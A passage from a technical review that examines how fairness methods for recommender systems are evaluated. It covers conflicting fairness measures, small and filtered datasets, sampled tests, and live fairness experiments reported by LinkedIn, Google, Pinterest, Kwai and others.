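| MovieLens-1M | 65% | 58% | 33% |
| Amazon Office | 69% | 29% | 34% |

Testing AFRL only with DeepFM on MovieLens-100K would suggest that it reduces performance only slightly. On the larger MovieLens dataset, which has ratings from the same website, the loss is eight or nine times as large. The comparison puts AFRL at somewhat of a disadvantage, since Zhang and colleagues chose every method's settings using a score based on their own definition of fairness. That may explain why the losses are high, but not why they vary so much.

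The study of provider exposure shows how the ranking of methods can change between datasets. On Amazon Beauty, the re-ranker FairRec had the lowest accuracy of nine fairness methods and the most unequal exposure. On Amazon Movies & TV, it had the second-highest accuracy. Some changes in rank mean little, because three of the methods on Amazon Beauty were within 0.0003 of each other, but FairRec's move from last to second is too large to dismiss for that reason.

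### When the measures disagree

The same set of lists can be fairer by one measure and less fair by another. In the same study, the re-ranker ElasticRank lowered the Gini index on Amazon Beauty from 0.726 to 0.642 but raised the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of exposure divided by its average, from 2.07 to 3.33. Lower values of both measures mean more equal exposure. They can move in opposite directions when many small providers gain a little while one or two large ones pull further ahead, because the coefficient of variation is very sensitive to extreme values. The winning method, whose settings the study selected by the Gini index, had the same problem to a lesser degree, with its coefficient of variation on Amazon Beauty rising from 2.07 to 2.25.

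Measures based on different ideas of fairness can conflict more seriously. In 2022, Boratto and colleagues tested a training penalty meant to make predicted ratings independent of gender. On MovieLens, it reduced the difference between the distributions of predicted ratings for men and women from 0.056 to 0.032, but the difference in prediction error between them grew from 0.029 to 0.046. The same happened on Last.fm. This is probably because men and women rate some things differently, so identical predictions are wrong more often for one group.

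Researchers often judge methods like AFRL by whether a second model can still guess a user's gender from the recommender's internal representations. *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations* (2026) concludes that this test is a poor substitute for examining the recommendations. Models that hid gender equally well differed in how much their recommendations depended on it.

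A few measures fail for arithmetical reasons. One counts the items that get at least an equal share of the available places, with that share rounded down to a whole number. When there are more items than places, the share rounds down to zero, so every item passes even if most never appear. Rampisela lists this flaw in existing measures, along with division by zero.

### Fair to groups, unfair to individuals

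Group fairness does not guarantee individual fairness, and Rampisela and colleagues measured how far the two diverge in practice. They used four small language models to recommend films, jobs and music, and applied the same inequality measures to groups and to individuals. For films, they divided the users into twelve groups by gender, age and occupation. The most accurate model had a Gini index of 0.130 between the groups, which is fairly equal, but 0.705 between individual users. They report similar results for conventional recommenders.

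Some of this contrast comes from the test itself. The model recommended at least one suitable film to only 38% of users, so the other 62% had an NDCG of zero. With that many zeros, the Gini index cannot be below 0.62, even if all other users have equal scores. It is also partly luck whether any of the ten recommended films matches one of a user's few hidden films, and averaging over a group removes much of that luck. The Gini index of 0.705 therefore does not measure unfair treatment alone. The result still shows that a small gap between groups is not evidence of similar quality within them.

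Here too, the fairness results depended on the measure. The least accurate model was the fairest to individuals when fairness was measured by the standard deviation of users' scores, since low scores leave little room for differences. The most accurate model was the fairest under the Gini index, which takes the average score into account. No measure of individual fairness consistently ranked the models in the same order as any measure of group fairness.

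### One score for fairness and relevance

Because there are so many measures, researchers are tempted to combine accuracy and fairness in a single number, as Zhang and colleagues do by multiplying them. On Amazon Office, using the NCF model, their method had an NDCG of 0.104, while a competing method had 0.231. Few shops would accept that loss of accuracy in exchange for the gain in fairness. The combined score still put their own method ahead, by 0.078 to 0.073, because it did much better on their definition of fairness.

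Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance in Recommender Systems with Pareto Frontier*, propose a more principled measure, distance to the Pareto frontier. Their program first uses the hidden test items to build the most relevant lists possible. It then replaces the most frequent items with neglected ones, step by step, until all items appear about equally often. The relevance and fairness at each step trace a curve. The evaluator picks a point on this curve, such as the midpoint, and scores each real recommender by its distance from that point.

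Their example has three recommenders and a midpoint at 0.766 for both relevance and fairness.

| Recommender | Relevance | Fairness | Average | Distance to midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.550 | 0.582 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.425 | 0.578 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.376 |

A simple average favours A, whose recommendations are fair but mostly irrelevant, whereas the distance measure favours C, which does moderately well on both fairness and relevance. In experiments with four recommenders, three re-rankers and six datasets, existing measures did not consistently agree with the distance measure. *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) then compares the constructed curve with the true one found by exhaustive search, and varies how distance is measured and how much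 weight fairness receives. It concludes that the measure is more robust than the earlier joint scores.

Oddly, the method still penalises a recommender for being fairer than the midpoint. In the example, if A's surplus fairness did not count against it, its distance would be 0.566 and it would beat B instead of coming last. More importantly, someone has to decide how much fairness should weigh against relevance. The method is an improvement because it makes this decision explicit, but the right weight cannot be determined from public data.

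### What one benchmark can predict

FairRec ranked last on Amazon Beauty but near the top on Amazon Movies & TV, even though both datasets come from the same shop and the same researchers tested the same methods on them with the same code. A company choosing a fairness method for its own recommender therefore has little reason to expect either ranking to hold for a system with different users, items, models and number of stages.

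Datasets do sometimes agree closely on how methods rank, though. In that study, seven of the nine methods ran on all three datasets. Their ranking by NDCG was almost the same on Movies & TV as on RateBeer, with a rank correlation of 0.93, while the correlation between Amazon Beauty and either of the others was 0.61. But nothing known beforehand about the three datasets would have singled out Movies & TV and RateBeer as the pair that agreed most. A company cannot tell which public dataset, if any, resembles its own system in the ways that affect how methods rank.

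The usual reply is that benchmarks can rule methods out even if they do not predict a deployed system's results. Boratto and colleagues (2023) present their eight criteria as checks to make before putting a method into practice, and some failures are informative on any dataset. FairRec and one other method did not finish on RateBeer's 49,000 beers in the time allowed, so they are poor candidates for a catalogue of millions, at least in their present form. A method that reverses a gap instead of closing it, or whose code nobody else can run, also deserves suspicion. Low accuracy on one dataset is a weaker reason to reject a method, as FairRec's second place on the Movies & TV dataset shows.

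Benchmarks also allow controlled comparisons that would be slow and expensive with live users. The exposure study, for example, kept the recommender and the data fixed and changed only the fairness objective. On all three datasets, treating large and small providers as separate groups preserved more accuracy than using a single target for all providers, at a similar level of fairness. An engineer could try that design first, though the loss in her own system may not be 6% or 13%.

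## What public datasets leave out

An engineer's system may lose more or less performance than public tests suggest, because its users, items and groups differ from those in the data. Fairness research relies heavily on a few datasets, most of them about films or music. *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 157 papers and found that more than a third used a MovieLens dataset. On user fairness, *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Vassøy and Langseth, 2023) counted 27 studies that used MovieLens and eight that used Last.fm, while no other dataset appeared in more than four.

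Fairness studies of recommenders built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, still often use MovieLens. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the datasets used in just over forty of these studies. Eighteen used some version of MovieLens, including 12 that used MovieLens-1M, whose ratings date from 2000. Only three used job data from the recruitment site CareerBuilder.

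Job data are rare in recommender research generally. Mancino and colleagues sorted the 270 datasets used in 517 papers by subject. Films accounted for nearly a quarter of all uses, and jobs had no category of their own. The data from the 2016 RecSys Challenge, a research contest on job recommendation, are no longer available at the published address. Companies have good reason to withhold such records, since outsiders can sometimes identify people in supposedly anonymous data.

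### Small groups and noisy gaps

The datasets are also small. Boratto and colleagues searched the public datasets used with the eight methods they tested in 2022 for ones with at least 200,000 ratings and at least one protected characteristic, such as gender or age. Only two qualified. MovieLens-1M had 6,040 users, and a Last.fm dataset had 268 after the researchers removed people with missing or impossible details or too few artists. *Group fairness without demographics using social networks* (2023) used data on 1,090 users of the music service Deezer. At the upper end, *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* (2025) used MovieLens-20M, which has 138,000 users, compared with LinkedIn's more than a billion members.

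In a small dataset, it is hard to tell a real gap between groups from chance. Suppose a test hides one film per user and counts a hit if the film appears in the user's top ten, and about 20% of users get a hit. MovieLens-1M has 1,709 women and 4,331 men. The standard error of the difference between their hit rates, which measures how much that difference would vary by chance, is

√(0.2 × 0.8 × (1/1,709 + 1/4,331)) = 0.0114

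or 1.14 percentage points. By the usual 5% standard, a gap has to exceed 1.96 times this figure, or about 2.2 points, before researchers treat it as more than noise. Hit rates of 19% for women and 21% for men would not pass. The same calculation for other group sizes gives these limits:

| Users in the two groups | Smallest gap that stands out from noise |
|---|---|
| 134 and 134 (the Last.fm users, if evenly split) | 9.6 points |
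| 175 and 445 (the 620 MovieLens-1M users left after a split by date, if the gender ratio stayed the same) | 7.0 points |
| 432 and 658 (the Deezer users) | 4.9 points |
| 1,709 and 4,331 (MovieLens-1M) | 2.2 points |
| 10 million and 10 million | 0.035 points |

With ten million users per group, almost any gap is statistically significant, but it is harder to judge whether the gap matters. A gap of 0.035 percentage points would mean about 3,500 fewer hits in a group that size.

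A change in the gap between groups can be measured more precisely than the gap itself, because researchers measure the same users before and after applying a fairness method, and much of the random error cancels. But if the original gap was no larger than the random error, they may be correcting a difference that does not exist.

### Stand-ins for protected groups

When a dataset lacks protected characteristics, researchers define groups by other attributes. *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* compares horror films with other films, documentaries with other films, and films from before 1990 with later ones. Deldjoo and colleagues found that studies of fairness to items often group items by popularity, usually without explaining why recommending popular films would be unfair.

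Grouping items by popularity may exaggerate how much fairness reduces performance. Unpopular items have few ratings by definition, so a rule that promotes them will usually lower the score in an offline test. By contrast, men and women who apply for the same job may have almost identical relevance scores, so equal exposure reduces performance very little, as in Singh and Joachims's example. The re-ranking experiments on Last.fm confirmed that the choice of groups matters, but the claim that popularity groups overstate the loss for protected groups is so far only an argument.

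Other researchers guess the missing characteristics. Vassøy and Langseth cite one study that inferred Yelp users' gender from their names, and another that used US statistics on race and religion to estimate whether two people shared a faith. Wrong guesses usually make the gap in how well a recommender serves two groups look smaller. If the groups are equal in size and the guesses are right for 90% of each, 10% of the people in each labelled group belong to the other. The measured gap is then 80% of the true one, provided the errors are unrelated to how well the recommender serves people.

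Even recorded characteristics can be too coarse. MovieLens-1M has seven age ranges, which Boratto and colleagues merged into two because many methods can handle only two groups. If the youngest and oldest users both got poor recommendations, the merged groups could still look equal.

According to Ma and colleagues, protected characteristics of providers are rarely available. Some studies of language models avoid this problem for users by writing the characteristic into the request. They ask for films for a woman, then for a man, and compare the two lists. This requires no real users, but Ma and colleagues caution that a difference between the lists may reflect a real difference in preferences.

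### Users and films removed before the test

Researchers usually remove users and items with few interactions, which can change a dataset a great deal. All versions of MovieLens but one are released with only users who have at least 20 ratings. When Winter (2025) applied the same threshold to five unfiltered datasets in *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML*, four of them kept no more than 15% of their users.

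Winter trained eleven algorithms on data filtered at several thresholds. When the test users had passed the same filter, most of the older algorithms scored higher as the filter became stricter. When the test included less active users, whom a deployed system also has to serve, the scores of four of these algorithms were on average 95% lower, and the ranking of the algorithms changed. Part of this drop was probably unavoidable, because a model cannot learn the tastes of people missing from its training data.

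Winter measured only accuracy, but the same filter could also change fairness results, because the people it removes often get the worst recommendations. *No prejudice! Fair Federated Graph Neural Networks for Personalized Recommendation* (2023) even presents a 20-interaction filter as a precaution, on the grounds that unequal amounts of data may cause unfairness. If so, the filter removes part of the unfairness before the test begins.

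In that paper, the filter removed only 26 of the 943 users in MovieLens-100K but 745 of the 1,682 films. With ten recommendations per user, equal exposure would give each film about six appearances before the filter and ten after it. Most of the removed films had few ratings. A provider-fairness rule that had to promote them as well would probably reduce accuracy more than the filtered test shows.

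Some filters are more drastic. *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (2021) kept only the 15,000 users and 15,000 films with the most interactions in MovieLens-20M. *Group fairness without demographics using social networks* compared Last.fm users by country but dropped every country with fewer than 100 users, so its fairness results don't cover the smallest national groups.

Yao and Huang (2017), in *New Fairness Metrics for Recommendation that Embrace Differences*, selected five film genres with different kinds of gender imbalance and kept the 2,953 users who had rated at least 50 of those films. This is a sensible way to produce a visible gap for testing a new metric. But *A Fairness-aware Hybrid Recommender System* (2018) reused the selection to test a fairness method, and an improvement is easier to show on data chosen for its imbalance.

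Small decisions about the data can matter too. *Where Do We Go From Here?* (2022) removed users and items with fewer than five ratings from an Amazon dataset. Removing users before items, rather than after, changed the number of remaining users by about 22,000.

Two experiments have directly measured how data preparation affects fairness. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024), which did not involve recommenders, examined nine papers that used the same bank dataset and found seven different combinations of preparation choices, such as where to divide people by age. These choices hardly affected which models looked most accurate, but strongly affected which looked fairest. *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026) tested a recommender built on a language model. Balancing demographic groups in the training examples, or adding information about the items, had mixed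 effects on both the quality of the recommendations and their sensitivity to a user's stated characteristics. Neither experiment measured how removing inactive users changes the amount by which a fairness rule reduces performance.

### Clicks on what an older system showed

The recommender on the MovieLens website influences which films people rate. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) describes how the first row of the home page shows each user eight "top picks" with their predicted ratings. The site also encouraged new users to rate popular films first. In *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens*, Fan and colleagues (2023) argue that this process helps certain models do well on MovieLens and that the same models may do worse elsewhere.

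The effect on a measured trade-off could be large. Suppose an older system showed a studio film to 1,000 people, of whom 200 liked it, and an independent film to 50 people, of whom 15 liked it. An offline test counts only the logged likes, so recommending the independent film to everyone instead of the studio film would appear to lose more than 90% of the hits. Yet 30% of the people who saw the independent film liked it, compared with 20% for the studio film. If those 50 people were typical, the change would increase the number of likes by half.

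The older system probably showed the independent film to the people most likely to enjoy it, so 30% may be too high for everyone else. We can't tell from the log alone. Fan and colleagues ran experiments on how the process that produced the MovieLens data affects accuracy, but researchers still disagree about how it affects the loss in performance from making recommendations fairer.

### One film against 99 others

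To save time, some tests rank the hidden item against a small random sample instead of the whole catalogue, as Zhang and colleagues' test does with 99 films. Rampisela and her co-authors note in *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems* (2023) that such tests give higher scores than a full ranking.

Sampling can also hide a gap between groups. MovieLens-1M has about 3,700 films, so a sample of 99 contains roughly one film in 37. Suppose a model typically ranks the hidden film 5th for men and 100th for women. In a full test, men get a hit in the top ten and women do not. In the sampled test, a woman's hidden film competes with only a few of the 99 films that the model ranks above it, on average fewer than three. She therefore nearly always gets a hit as well, and the gap disappears. (NDCG would still show part of it.)

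A sampled test can also show a gap that the full test does not. If the typical ranks are 200th for men and 600th for women, neither group gets a hit in the full test. In the sampled test, about five films rank above a man's hidden film and about 16 above a woman's, so most men get a hit and most women do not. A fairness method could then reduce accuracy to close a gap that no user would notice in a list of ten. This example is only arithmetic and does not show how often sampling has distorted published fairness results.

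### Without the rest of the system

Film data also lack much of what matters in decisions about work. MovieLens is a non-commercial site, and a bad suggestion there wastes an evening at most. A vacancy usually goes to one applicant, while any number of people can watch the same film.

It is unclear whether film data understate or overstate how much performance a job recommender loses when it must be fair to candidates. Greenwood and colleagues showed that a fairness rule reduces performance less when users have diverse tastes. If employers looking for an accountant agree more about candidates than viewers do about films, film data will understate the loss. But if qualified men and women have very similar scores, film data may overstate it. To find out, researchers would have to run the same methods on film and job data and compare the losses.

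On a public dataset, a researcher's model can usually rank every item, with no retrieval stage before it. Suppose retrieval in a deployed system passes on 100 candidates for a job, five of them women. A re-ranker can then place at most five women in the top 20, or 25%, however much accuracy the operator gives up. A test on the full dataset would show a trade-off curve between accuracy and the share of women that continues well beyond 25%. Public data do not include the candidates that retrieval rejected, so researchers cannot use them to measure how often retrieval imposes such a limit.

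Offline tests also don't measure how people react to the new lists, and few studies do. Of the 83 technical papers that Deldjoo and colleagues classified by method, six involved people in an experiment and three reported a test on a live system. In the whole review, only 16 works considered conditions that change over time. Vassøy and Langseth found no live tests in their survey of research on user fairness.

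People's reactions to recommendations can contradict offline results. Deldjoo and colleagues cite a study in which a method made job recommendations fairer without reducing accuracy, yet participants preferred the original recommendations. An operator who relied on the accuracy score would not have expected that preference.

### Logs released by companies

Some companies have published much larger records of their own systems, which fill a few of these gaps. Tenrec, from the Chinese company Tencent, covers about five million users of news and video apps. It includes their gender and age, and the items they saw but did not click on, so researchers can tell which items a user ignored and which were never shown.

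KuaiRand, a dataset from the video app Kuaishou, has only about 27,000 users, but the company inserted randomly chosen videos into their feeds. The responses to these videos are therefore not limited to users whom the older system would have matched with them. In the example of the independent film, such data would show whether the 30% holds for viewers in general. However, KuaiRand describes its users mainly by their activity and by coded traits whose meaning Kuaishou has not disclosed, so it is of little use for comparing women with men.

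Yambda, from the Russian company Yandex, contains nearly five billion interactions by a million users of a music service. It records whether a listener reached a track through a recommendation, but it includes no gender or age data. None of these three datasets has both protected characteristics and random exposure.

Rampisela's thesis offers a limited comparison between a company's log (QK-video, part of Tenrec) and the usual datasets (Last.fm, Amazon and MovieLens-10M). It tests fairness to individual items. On all four datasets, the most accurate recommender was generally not the one that spread exposure most evenly.

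The datasets differed in how the measures related to each other. Some measures combine fairness with relevance and give good scores to lists that put relevant items first. On QK-video and Last.fm, these measures ranked the recommenders almost in the opposite order to measures of exposure alone, with rank correlations between −0.57 and −0.79. On Amazon and MovieLens-10M, the correlations were between −0.29 and 0.14, so the two kinds of measure were only weakly related. QK-video, Tencent's video log, therefore resembled Last.fm, a small music dataset, more than it resembled MovieLens. One log is too few to establish a pattern, and these tests did not use the gender and age data that make Tenrec unusual. But the comparison suggests that a large company's log will not necessarily give different fairness results from an ordinary benchmark.

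## Fairness tests that companies ran on live users

To find out how people respond to fairer lists, a company has to change the lists for some of its users. LinkedIn did this in 2018 with the tool recruiters use to search for candidates. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) reports the results. Few companies have described a live fairness test in as much detail, although this one is now eight years old.

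### Gender balance in LinkedIn's candidate search

A recruiter enters requirements such as a job title and a city, and the tool ranks the members who meet them. At the time of the test, the ranking model was optimized for successful hires. Geyik and colleagues wanted the top of the list to have the same gender mix as all members who met the requirements. If 60% of the matching accountants were women, women should hold about 60% of the first 25 places and of the first 100. This target treats everyone who meets the requirements as equally qualified. The system used an inferred gender for each member.

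The paper measures the distance from the target by skew:

Skew@k for a group = ln(the group's share of the top k / its desired share)

Skew is zero when a group has exactly its desired share and negative when it has less. MinSkew@k is the skew of the worst-represented group, which is the lowest of any group. Suppose 32,000 men and 48,000 women match a search, and the top 100 contains 20 men and 80 women. The desired shares are 40% for men and 60% for women, so skew is ln(0.20/0.40) = −0.69 for men and ln(0.80/0.60) = 0.29 for women. MinSkew@100 is therefore −0.69.

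Geyik and colleagues use the same numbers in their example but report −0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm of one half. Their definition specifies the natural logarithm, so it is somewhat unclear which base the live results use.

DetGreedy, the rule that LinkedIn tested, fills the list from the top, one place at a time. At position k, each group's minimum is its desired share times k, rounded down, and its maximum is the same product rounded up. If any groups would otherwise fall below their minimums, the place goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate from those groups. If not, it goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group still below its maximum.

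Suppose the target is 60% women and 40% men. The men score 0.95, 0.9 and 0.85, and the women score 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5.

| Position | Minimum women, men | Maximum women, men | Who gets the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | Man (0.95), the highest score |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | Woman (0.7), to meet the minimum |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | Man (0.9), the highest score |
| 4 | 2, 1 | 3, 2 | Woman (0.6), to meet the minimum |
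| 5 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | Woman (0.5), to meet the minimum |

The result is M W M W W, whereas sorting by score gives M M M W W. MinSkew@5 improves from −0.41 to 0. If the scores are the true relevance, NDCG falls from 1 to 0.926.

DetGreedy always meets the minimums when there are up to three groups and enough candidates in each. It can fail with four or more, because two groups may need the same place. Geyik and colleagues also designed three more cautious rules. They chose DetGreedy for the live test because it was simple, had kept the highest NDCG of the four in simulations, and suited a tool that dealt only with gender. Testing several rules at once would also have left fewer recruiters for each.

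The tool ranks the matching candidates with one model and passes the best of them to a second. LinkedIn used the rule to adjust the order after each step, because otherwise the second model might have received too few women to fill the places meant for them.

The test ran for three weeks. A random half of several hundred thousand recruiters got the adjusted lists, and the rest kept the old ones. A search counted as representative if every gender met its minimum at every position. The share of such searches rose from 33% to 95%, and average MinSkew@100 rose from −0.259 to −0.011. If MinSkew was calculated with the natural logarithm, the worst-represented gender went from about 77% to 99% of its desired share. If LinkedIn's engineers used base 10, as in the worked example, it started at about 55%.

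Some of this improvement was automatic, because the rule enforces the property being measured. The effect on recruiters was less predictable, but the numbers of messages sent and accepted both stayed within 1% of the old level, with p-values above 0.5. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the change had no effect. LinkedIn then gave the adjusted lists to all its recruiters worldwide.

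Messages are an imperfect measure of hires, the ranking model's goal, because a recruiter who plans to contact twenty people can send twenty messages from either list. Acceptances are more informative, since they would probably fall if the promoted candidates were less interested, but an interested candidate may still be unsuitable. Geyik and colleagues also report only totals, so their results do not show whether women received more messages. Outside researchers audited the same product in 2025.

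### Tests at Google, LinkedIn and Pinterest

Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, worked on a large Google recommender that under-ranked a small group of items. To measure users' preferences independently of the existing ranking, they had the system pick two relevant items at random on a small share of requests and show them in second and third place, in random order. When a user clicked one of them, the researchers checked whether the model would have ranked it above the other.

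In pairs with one item from each group, the model was right 35.6% more often when the user had clicked the majority group's item. Beutel and colleagues then added a training penalty that grew when the model's accuracy depended on the clicked item's group. This advantage fell to 2.6%, partly because accuracy for the majority's items declined. When both items came from the same group, the majority's advantage grew slightly, from 14.9% to 16.7%.

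These fairness figures come from stored responses to the random pairs. The live tests measured engagement, which was "neutral" in most of them, and the paper doesn't describe the exceptions. The disadvantaged group made up only about 0.2% of all items, so the effect of even a large change in how people responded to those items could be too small to notice in total engagement.

LinkedIn's second published test covered its suggestions for new connections. Members who rarely use the site had few chances to appear in the suggestions, and the model learned from the resulting lack of invitations. Nandy, DiCiccio and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems*, adjusted the scores to reflect each candidate's rank within their own group, either frequent or infrequent members. A score that beats 80% of the infrequent members who received invitations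 counts the same as one that beats 80% of the frequent members who did. The method also corrects for position, because people invite candidates near the top more often regardless of their quality.

Invitations involving infrequent members rose by 5.72% and acceptances by 4.85%. The paper describes the effect on frequent members only as "neutral". It is also inconsistent about whether infrequent members received these invitations (main text) or sent them (results caption). A stricter version of the method, which also equalises the scores of candidates who received no invitation, produced about half the gain.

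Nandy and colleagues also ran a simulation in which performance rose as the method made the ranking fairer. They present it as a counterexample to the belief that fairness and performance always conflict. The counterexample is valid, but the simulation builds a large error into the scores. An unwanted item from the favoured group scores 2.0 on average, while a wanted item from the other group scores only 1.6. Correcting such an error should improve performance, as the theory of biased scores predicts. LinkedIn's old scores may have had a milder form of the same problem.

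Pinterest wanted its fashion and beauty results to show people of all skin tones. *Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja and colleagues, 2023) describes a series of live tests between 2020 and 2023. A computer-vision model assigns each picture to a skin-tone range, and the diversity measure is the share of requests for which every range appears among the top results. The measure concerns the people in the pictures, who may not be the providers, so it is only loosely a form of provider fairness.

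Pinterest's first method, round-robin, takes the best-scoring picture from each range in turn. Its second, a determinantal point process (DPP), adds pictures one by one, scoring each on its predicted usefulness plus a bonus for differing from the pictures just above it. Engineers can adjust the bonus's weight, whereas round-robin doesn't account for how much usefulness is lost by choosing a picture once it is a candidate.

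In a ten-week test on product recommendations in late 2020, round-robin raised diversity by 270% with a "neutral" effect on engagement. In spring 2022, Silva and colleagues tested DPP against round-robin. DPP lowered diversity slightly, but it raised clicks and saves by more than 5% and the share of users who bought something by 1.3%. Engagement under round-robin had therefore been well below what was achievable, even if it was no lower than with the old lists. Round-robin may also have reduced engagement in a way that the first test missed.

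Pinterest also changed retrieval. In search, a rule that reserved room for under-represented skin tones raised diversity by a further 14%, and engagement also improved. For product recommendations, a similar change made the candidates 8% more diverse but the final lists only about 1% more diverse. Retrieving more diverse candidates helps little if the ranking stage still places them near the bottom.

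### Video and delivery platforms in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent tests concern fairness to small or new providers rather than fairness between men and women. On Kwai, a short-video platform with more than 100 million users, a few videos get most of the attention. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes DualRec, which reverses the usual procedure by selecting 200 suitable users for each new video. It then raises the video's score when those users next open the app. DualRec favours users who are likely to press "like" or comment, because creators see these reactions and post more often after receiving them.

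Chen and colleagues reserved 2% of exposure for DualRec's choices. They split both creators and users into separate groups, so that users in one group could not see videos from the other. The old system already favoured new videos with little exposure, using a method that they compare to the re-ranker FairRec. Compared with that system, the first version of DualRec increased the number of new videos shown at least 1,000 times by 11.7% in a week. Four later versions each improved on the one before. In a separate test of the final version, the number of creators who posted each day was 2.9% higher after 21 days.

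Chen and colleagues tracked daily users and watch time as measures of the effect on viewers. They state that neither fell in any of the tests, but they leave out the figures "for simplicity".

A food and shopping delivery service reported a loss more openly in *Balancing Trial and Reorder* (2026), which describes a ranking model that promotes merchants a customer has not yet ordered from. This could help less established merchants, although the model's purpose is commercial and it has no fairness target. In a two-week test in ten countries, the first version raised the rate of first-time orders by 5.5% and conversions, the share of visits that end in an order, by 0.16%. But advertising revenue fell significantly, and it fell by 0.43% in the test of a later version. The paper attributes the losses to the separate advertising system, which still used a variant of an older ranking model.

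Spotify's often-cited 2018 study used counterfactual estimation rather than a live test. It estimated from logged responses how satisfied users would have been under a different selection rule. According to the survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), the study used records of 400,000 users, 49,000 artists and 5,000 playlists. Estimated satisfaction fell by 35% when the rule considered only fairness to artists, but hardly fell when fairness had a weight of 20% or less.

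| System and source | Intended to benefit | Length | Change in fairness or exposure | Reported effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn candidate search, Geyik and colleagues | Under-represented gender | 3 weeks | Representative searches 33% → 95% | Messages sent and accepted within 1%, p > 0.5 |
| Google recommender, Beutel and colleagues | A group with 0.2% of items | Not stated | Majority's advantage 35.6% → 2.6% (stored responses) | Engagement "neutral" in most tests |
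| LinkedIn connections, Nandy and colleagues | Infrequent members | Not stated | Invitations +5.72%, acceptances +4.85% | "Neutral" for frequent members |
| Pinterest search, Silva and colleagues | All skin tones | 5 weeks | Diversity +250% | Engagement up, size not stated |
| Pinterest products, Silva and colleagues | All skin tones | 10 weeks | Diversity +270% | Engagement "neutral" |
| Pinterest feed for new users, Silva and colleagues | All skin tones | 4 weeks | Diversity +650% | Engagement "neutral" |
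| Kwai, Chen and colleagues | New videos and their creators | 7 days; 21 for creators | Videos shown 1,000 times +11.7%; active creators +2.9% | No fall for viewers, figures withheld |
| Delivery service, *Balancing Trial and Reorder* | Merchants new to the customer | 2 weeks | First-time orders +5.5% | Conversions +0.16%; advertising revenue down |
| Spotify, as described in *Fairness in Ranking* | Artists | No live test: estimated from logs | Depends on the weight of fairness | Satisfaction −35% at full weight, little loss up to 20% |

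### "No significant change" is not "no cost"

A test may find no significant loss because the loss is zero or because the data are too noisy to reveal it. A p-value above 0.5 does not distinguish between these explanations. A confidence interval is more useful, because it gives the range of true effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. *Multi-channel Uplift Policy Learning* (2026), which concerns marketing budgets and not fairness, calls the return on marketing spending "statistically unchanged" after a two-week test. The estimate was −0.1%, with a 95% interval from −1.8% to +1.5%. A loss of 1.5% would fit these data, and so would a gain of 1%. (Other rows of the same results contain slips, including an estimate that lies outside its own interval.)

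LinkedIn's "± 1%" is harder to interpret. If it is a confidence interval, the test ruled out losses much larger than 1%. If it means only that the observed change was smaller than 1%, the true loss could have been larger. For example, if messages fell by 1% with a p-value just above 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of about 3.9% to a gain of about 1.9%.

A rough calculation suggests that a test of this size could easily miss a loss of 1%. Assume 150,000 recruiters in each group, and assume that the standard deviation of messages per recruiter is three times the average, which is plausible if a few recruiters send most of the messages. The standard error of the relative difference is then

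3 × √(2/150,000) = 0.011

or 1.1%, and the 95% interval extends about 2.1 percentage points on either side of the estimate. For an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 1%, LinkedIn would have needed about 1.4 million recruiters per group. Geyik and colleagues do not report the actual spread. If it was half as large, the interval would be half as wide.

To support a claim that a fairness change causes no meaningful loss in performance, an operator needs an equivalence test or its one-sided form, a non-inferiority test. The operator sets the largest acceptable loss beforehand, say 0.5%, and then checks whether the whole confidence interval for the change in performance lies above −0.5%. None of the fairness papers in the table reports such a test.

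Large platforms care about effects smaller than the half-percent limit. In *ConAlign*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a method that uses randomly inserted videos to correct the bias in click data, running it on the Chinese video app Kuaishou. They report as a success a 0.069% rise in daily users, with an interval from 0.01% to 0.13%. A 1% loss would be more than fourteen times as large. On Kwai, where about 30% of users are active on a given day, it would mean roughly 300,000 fewer people a day.

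*MERIT* (2025) describes a hotel-ranking model for the Chinese travel site Fliggy that considers both merchants' quality and customers' preferences. In a two-week test in July 2022, the model raised sales by 0.97%, which the paper equates to nearly one million yuan. A fairness rule that reduced sales by the same percentage could pass as "neutral" in a noisy test, though few managers would consider the money negligible. An operator needs to know the size of the loss to judge whether the fairness is worth it.

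### What companies choose to publish

All the live tests in the table come from the companies' own papers. LinkedIn, Pinterest and Kwai each describe a system they later deployed. A company that abandoned a fairness rule because it cost 3% of sales would have little reason to announce this, and might have good legal and commercial reasons not to. The published tests therefore probably understate the losses caused by fairness rules. Nobody outside the companies knows how many tests were run, so it is impossible to estimate by how much.

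Relative figures are harder to interpret because they omit the starting value. Pinterest's 650% gain in diversity for new users could be a rise from 2% of requests to 15%, or from 12% to 90%. The starting value cannot have been above about 13%, because the final share cannot exceed 100%. Beutel and colleagues withheld absolute accuracy as sensitive. A 35.6% advantage for the majority group could mean that the model was right 80% of the time for that group and 59% for the smaller one, or 60% and 44%, which would be worse than chance for the smaller group.

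None of these papers released the data from its live tests, so outsiders cannot calculate the missing intervals or look for losses among particular users. Silva and colleagues do give dates, approximate group sizes and a significance threshold. A "neutral" result from their ten-week test, with a few million users per group, is probably stronger evidence than a "neutral" result from Nandy and colleagues, who report neither a duration nor a number of users.

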